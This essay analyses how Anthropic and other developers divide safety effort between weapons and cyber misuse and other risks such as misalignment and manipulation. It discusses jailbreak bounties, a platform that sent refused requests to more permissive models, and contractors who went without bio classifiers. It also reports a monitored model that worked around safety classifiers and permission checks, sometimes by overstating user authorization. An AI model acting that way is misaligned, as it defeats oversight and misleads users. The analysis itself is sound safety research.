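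David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), took Anthropic's report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That is true of the criminals and spies described elsewhere in the report, but on biology Stiefel's reading goes further than Anthropic did.

### How much one developer's safeguards can remove

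Stiefel also argues that the risks remain manageable because companies and governments are investing in safeguards. Expert forecasts seem to support this. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza virus, safeguards cut the median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths by about two-thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. That would avert at least 850 expected deaths a year.

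A single AI developer cannot take credit for all of that, because it controls only its own models. The package included protections against jailbreaking, a requirement that companies keep the weights of leading models private, and a law requiring DNA companies to screen their customers and orders.

In the chikungunya case, the platform's developer built a system that sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the system as a fix for unnecessary refusals. When an attacker can switch models, one company's safeguards deny them only the extra help its model would have given over the next best one available.

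Casper likewise expects the first large AI-enabled attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Safeguards at the most careful companies would not prevent either kind of attack. The pre-mortem's nine predictions can be tested against events, but they are about how an attack would happen and don't estimate how much developers' own work reduces the risk.

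Defenders can answer that the extra help matters most when a company's model is well ahead of the alternatives, as the strongest closed models have been. The bird flu researcher did end up with weaker models. Safeguards also allow time for slower measures. In its June proposal, Anthropic asked for public investment in disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, which take years to build and which it said no single actor could provide. After the five cases, it concluded that classifiers alone could not separate good uses of advanced biology from bad ones, and that it would have to limit the strongest capabilities to users it had vetted.

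The third claim is therefore true in a limited form. Safeguards can remove a worthwhile share of the biological risk while a leading model offers help that other models do not.

### Two invented risks

The rule also shows when a developer is right to prioritize a risk it can measure. In a hypothetical case, risks A and B would each kill one million people, but B is four times as likely. One year's work by a safety team would reduce risk A by 10%, but nobody knows whether the same work would reduce risk B by 10% or only 0.5%.

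| | Risk A | Risk B, low estimate | Risk B, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Deaths | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of risk removed | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Expected deaths averted | 500 | 100 | 2,000 |

Measurability can raise A's priority because it helps the team remove more of the risk. Suppose that half of all safeguards against A fail, and only tests reveal which ones. A team that can test will replace the failed safeguards and remove the full 10%, averting 500 deaths. Without tests, it would remove 5% and avert 250 deaths on average. A developer should count this difference in tractability when it sets priorities.

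The lack of a test for B is not evidence of how many people B would kill, and it does not justify assuming the low estimate for B. Without any safeguards, B causes 20,000 expected deaths a year and A causes 5,000. If the two estimates for B are equally likely, work on B averts 1,050 deaths on average, about twice as many as work on A. Work on A averts more only if the high estimate has less than about a 21% chance of being correct.

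Even then, it would be worth finding out B's true figure. Say the chance is 20%. Work on B averts 480 deaths on average, so the team should choose A and avert 500. But if a study could reveal this figure before the team chose, there would be a 20% chance that the team would switch to B and avert 2,000 deaths. Otherwise it would stay with A and avert 500. The average is 800. If the study took a tenth of the team's year, the remaining nine-tenths would still avert 720 deaths on average, 220 more than a full year of work on A.

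Real risks are harder to compare than those in the example. The first team assigned to a risk usually achieves more than the tenth, so a developer that already has many people working on biology should consider what the next person would add, not what the whole group has achieved. Studies also rarely give a definite answer; the novice trial moved forecasters' median estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point. But a developer that has never tried to estimate how much it could reduce manipulation or loss of control is like the team that chose A without considering the study.

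## Where evaluation and mitigation effort goes

Premise 4 is that effort on weapons and cyber misuse displaces work on risks that matter as much or more. The best test would be to track how a developer divides its safety budget among risks over several years. Developers generally don't publish these budgets or how many staff work on each risk, but they do publish test reports, risk assessments, rewards for finding flaws, and lists of goals. Anyone can count what these contain, though each count is biased in its own way.

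### Pages in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, has more than 200 pages. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. In the table, each subject's page count runs from its first heading to the page before the next subject starts. The table leaves out the introduction, the summary of findings, the chapter on general capabilities and the appendix, which leaves 149 pages.

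| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 | 11% |
| Cyber | 14 | 9% |
| Automated research | 9 | 6% |
| Misalignment | 52 | 35% |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias and elections | 18 | 12% |
| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 13 | 9% |
| Model welfare | 27 | 18% |

Weapons and cyber misuse gets 30 pages, or 20%. Some of the material on agents is also about cyber misuse, and counting all of it would raise the share to 29%. Leaving out the pages on model welfare, which concerns possible harm to the model rather than to people, would make the share 25% on the narrower count and 35% on the wider one. Misalignment gets more pages than weapons and cyber misuse on every count.

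The lower figures are fairer because they include the 49-page alignment assessment, which Anthropic uses as evidence when it rates the risk from misalignment. A critic could get 71% by counting only the same document's chapters on cyber and on the risks in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where weapons and cyber fill 30 of 42 pages.

Page counts are still a poor measure of work. For the November card on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran an exercise with 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 in one about rare earths. Each participant had about 16 hours, according to the extracts that Mowshowitz quotes. If everyone used all of that time, the exercise took about 512 hours of people's time, not counting grading. In the September card, the results of all the human-run biology tests fill two pages, while an automated audit of the model's behavior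 fills 18.

Page counts also favor risks that are hard to measure, because a company without a decisive test has to argue at length. This shows in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which rely more on argument than its system cards do. The February 2026 edition has 45 pages on sabotage by AI models, 24 on chemical and biological weapons, and five on automated research. Weapons took up 32% of the pages on specific risks, and cyber had no section. By August, the section on misalignment had grown to at least 67 pages.

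These figures cover only one company. The GPT-6.2 card has a section for each of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories, and the Gemini 3 Pro report follows the domains of Google DeepMind's framework. Counting those sections would mostly repeat the earlier count of framework categories and wouldn't show how much work went into each.

### Goals and outside testers

Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals with deadlines. As of October 19, 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* had five:

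- harden the company's security across many small weaknesses
- build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks
- keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them
- propose how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies
- propose ways for governments to influence the pace of AI development

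None of the five goals is specifically about biology, and only one is mainly about misuse. This count probably understates Anthropic's work on biology, because the company uses these goals to push through projects that need many departments to cooperate, and a team that already runs a biology classifier may not need a public deadline to keep running it.

Outside testing follows a similar pattern. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate research and reviewed the five pages on that subject in the February Risk Report. The UK AI Security Institute's tests appear in the alignment chapter of the November card. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop of experts on its biology threat models. But outside groups choose their own specialties, so their involvement is weak evidence of where a developer spends its own money.

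The counts show that some risks get very little coverage in Anthropic's evaluations. For example, the only part of the September card specifically about influence campaigns is two pages long. But the counts do not show weapons and cyber misuse crowding out everything else.

### The safeguards built for biology

Weapons get a larger share of the safeguards than of the frameworks' text. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the ASL-3 protections the company introduced in May 2025. Anthropic designed them expecting that a beginner trying to make a weapon would need substantial guidance, asking dozens of questions over weeks or months. Such an attacker would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

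The safeguards are meant to make such tricks hard to find and quick to shut down. Classifiers block dangerous content while a user talks to the model, and more powerful ones check conversations afterward for jailbreaks. Customers with a legitimate need can get an exemption, but only after staff review their organization and its information security. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. When someone finds a jailbreak, the company can often adjust the classifier within one to ten days, although a fundamental weakness may take months to fix. Separate security measures protect the model's weights from theft.

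Anthropic offers $1,500 to $26,000 to people who find universal jailbreaks. It calculated that someone who needed 50 hours to find a very good one would earn $520 an hour. The 50 hours came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past an early classifier on the first question, four managed all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Their jailbreaks tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

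The result is good evidence that classifiers can slow down skilled attackers, but the challenge did not test the classifiers that Anthropic put into its products. Those were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer innocent requests. Both changes could make them weaker. They were smaller partly to save computation, since a second model has to read every conversation while the user waits. Classifiers that run afterward can be larger because no user is waiting for them.

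Anthropic also acknowledged that its safeguards offer less protection against attackers who need only a little help and against weapon-making methods it had not focused on, though it thought both were less likely. The five cases it disclosed in September 2026 fit the first warning, since they involved trained scientists.

By October 2026, more than two months ahead of its goal, Anthropic had automated much of the search for jailbreaks. It compared an automated system with the best human entries in its biology bounties, using eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system won in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

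### What the safeguards cost their users

Classifiers also block people who mean no harm. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The Decoder reported that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. That average is a poor measure of the effect on biologists, because most people never ask about biology. For example, if 2% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers interrupted half of them, that would affect only 1% of all sessions.

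Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It revised its written description of what the classifier should allow, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. If people asked similar questions before and after the change, about 85% of the original blocks had stopped requests that Anthropic was later willing to allow.

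The change did little for some of the people most affected, because the classifier still restricts virology and toxicology work that could be misused. Researchers in those fields can apply for access to Mythos through a life sciences verification program. In 2025, Anthropic vetted organizations on whether they were legitimate and how well they protected information. A university can probably show both more easily than an independent researcher can.

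The 85% cut also shows why the number of blocked requests is a bad measure of effort or danger. The number fell because Anthropic changed the classifier, and there is no sign that fewer people were seeking weapons.

Cyber safeguards can also interfere with harmless work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, even though both have the same weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the difference to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had chosen a wide safety margin while it worked on the classifiers, and would keep blocking some harmless uses for now.

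Safeguards against one risk can also increase another. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the weaker model that takes over when a safeguard is triggered. Sending a suspicious request to an older model reduces how much help an attacker can get, but it may leave an innocent user with a model that is easier to hijack.

### Safeguards for other risks

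Cyber safeguards are the most similar to those for biology. Fable has classifiers for both, and vetted users can apply for looser limits in either field. The biology program came first, and in September 2026 Anthropic was still planning a second program to give cyber defenders access to Mythos 5.1. By November, it had expanded both programs, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

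For misalignment, Anthropic relies mainly on testing models for dangerous goals and monitoring what they do inside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding this monitoring to most internal use of its leading models as agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This work followed tests in which models attacked outside systems, so failures in cyber evaluations led directly to more protection against misaligned AI.

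The monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases, less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorized. The model was trying to finish its user's task and did not appear to have a goal of its own.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed far less for automated research: continued monitoring of its models' research abilities and checks for dangerous goals. For new chemical and biological weapons, it listed only capability monitoring, because it had judged that its models could not yet help experts make them. It built safeguards against known weapons because it had judged that its models could already help beginners with those. This difference shows that measurability alone did not determine where Anthropic built safeguards.

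Manipulation is a more troubling case. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, without its usual refusals, could run an influence campaign by itself. The model scored in the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people.

Both reasons are sound, but Anthropic set aside the result of a weak manipulation test even though inconclusive evidence about biology had led it to assume the danger might be real and introduce its ASL-3 protections. The likely harm is much greater in biology, which may justify more caution there.

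### Which tools carry over

Some of what Anthropic built to address biological risks also protects against other risks. If much of it does, this work may have helped efforts on other risks more than it displaced them.

| Tool | Other uses | Where it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Stops thieves with any motive, and makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Misuse through the ordinary product |
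| Classifiers that block in real time | Cyberattacks, and attempts to copy a model's abilities, after retraining | Harm built from messages that each look innocent |
| Monitoring after the fact | Spying campaigns, and misbehavior by the company's own AI agents | Activity that nobody records |
| Vetted access | Cyber defense | Harm that a model does without a malicious user |
| Bounties and automated searches for jailbreaks | Probably classifiers in other fields | Risks with no forbidden answer to extract |
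| Biology tests and laboratory trials | Research methods, such as comparing people with and without a model | Direct evidence about any other risk |

Weight security helps against the widest range of risks, because a stolen model loses all its safeguards. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists weight security and blocking classifiers for internal use among its defenses against misaligned AI. But work on weight security may have drawn effort away from smaller security improvements, as Karnofsky feared. Anthropic's current goal of fixing many small weaknesses may be a response to this.

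Classifiers are harder to carry over to other risks, because Anthropic can reuse the method but needs new examples and new decisions about what to allow for each one. The classifier against copying a model's abilities shows that a tool developed for safety can also serve a commercial purpose. There is less reason to expect classifiers to work for manipulation, because the text alone may not show whether it is harmful. Unlike a weapon recipe, which is dangerous whoever reads it, a persuasive message about an election may be legitimate until someone sends it from a thousand fake accounts.

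Investigators can look for such patterns across accounts, including patterns of misuse that a framework doesn't cover. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) reports that the misuse Anthropic said it had blocked in September 2026 included surveillance as well as cyberattacks and biological research. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for surveillance.

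The tests themselves are the part of this work least useful for studying other risks. A virology question doesn't show whether a model will deceive its developer, and a laboratory equipped for growing cells is no use for studying elections. If work on biology displaced work on other risks, it most likely did so in evaluation, where the results have few other uses.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

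In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been running on a system where contractors talked to models and rated their answers to produce training data. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges without the classifiers between May 2025, when the company first deployed models with them, and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

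The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached any of Anthropic's review systems. Most of the contractors could ask whatever they liked. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thought someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired, most likely for red-teaming.

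To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same system, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 in full, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations whose content could be used for good or harm. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

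That conclusion is reasonable, since an attacker would probably need long-term help, but the review could have missed an impostor. Anthropic considered red-teaming the job most open to impostors, and red-teaming also explained most of the flagged conversations from outside the company. If ten of the 378 had come from someone abusing that job, and staff drew their 30 from the 378, they would have had about a 43% chance of missing all ten. Even if they had read one, it might have looked just like ordinary red-teaming.

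In a second failure involving the same contractor platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic discovered this after a tip from outside the company in April 2026. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and no one took model weights or customer data.

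Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the main gap was still open. It has since raised its assessment of the risk then from "very low" to "low", and admits that the original report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Because of the discovery, it also thinks other unknown problems of this kind are more likely. No other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web, so there is no way to tell whether Anthropic was more careless than other developers or only more open about its mistakes.

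The gap complicates the idea that developers measure models more closely than safeguards. Anthropic had tested its classifiers extensively, with hundreds of red-teamers and cash rewards. But those tests measured how well a classifier resists attack while it is running, so they could not reveal that it was off. A classifier that stops 99% of dangerous requests but covers only 90% of traffic stops about 89% overall, assuming the requests are spread evenly. An attacker who knows about the uncovered 10% can avoid the classifier.

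The September system card has a similar imbalance. The 16 pages on chemical and biological weapons are about what the model can do, and no heading there mentions safeguard tests. In the cyber chapter, half of the 14 pages are about how much the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack. Anthropic discusses its biological safeguards at length elsewhere, including in the Risk Reports, so the card doesn't show that the company neglected them. Still, checking that every route to the model passes through the classifier would probably have removed more risk than another biology benchmark. The next hour of work on biology may therefore be best spent on something quite different from what developers already do most.

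### Whether other work lost out

Anthropic has published one clear case, unrelated to weapons, of one safety project displacing another. In May 2026, it postponed a project to build a prototype of an extremely secure research environment from May 15 to September 30. Anthropic said it wanted to use the same resources for its broader effort to fix security weaknesses, which it expected to improve safety more. Staffing one safety project can therefore delay another, even when the company's overall resources are growing.

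The alignment goals offer weaker evidence. Anthropic had planned to test its arguments about alignment using models deliberately trained to misbehave, but in October 2026 it reported that it had done this less extensively than intended. In the same update, Anthropic announced that it had finished the automated search for jailbreaks early, having tested it on its biology classifiers. Anthropic did not give a reason for the shortfall, and the two projects may have needed different people, so the update does not show that biology took resources from alignment.

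Other evidence makes it hard to argue that work on weapons and cyber misuse has displaced alignment work. The Risk Report's section on misalignment grew by at least 22 pages between February and August, while the biological safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic also extended its monitoring of internal agents during 2026. This doesn't prove that alignment gets enough attention, and alignment work might have grown faster without the work on biology.

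Displacement is more plausible for manipulation and other gradual harms. They get few pages and no dedicated goal, and the tools developed for biology help with them least. Users may also tolerate only so many classifiers, so a company that has already annoyed biologists and programmers with two has a reason not to add a third, particularly for a danger it can't measure well. But displacement may not be why manipulation gets little effort. Anthropic may consider it less severe, or may not know which safeguards would work.

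Premise 4 is therefore plausible but unproven for manipulation, and the public record does not support it for misalignment at Anthropic. The best-documented case at OpenAI suggests spillover, because after the company rated Astra Critical in cyber, it required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. A stronger test would compare how many hours each developer's staff spent on each risk before and after the developer introduced its weapons safeguards.
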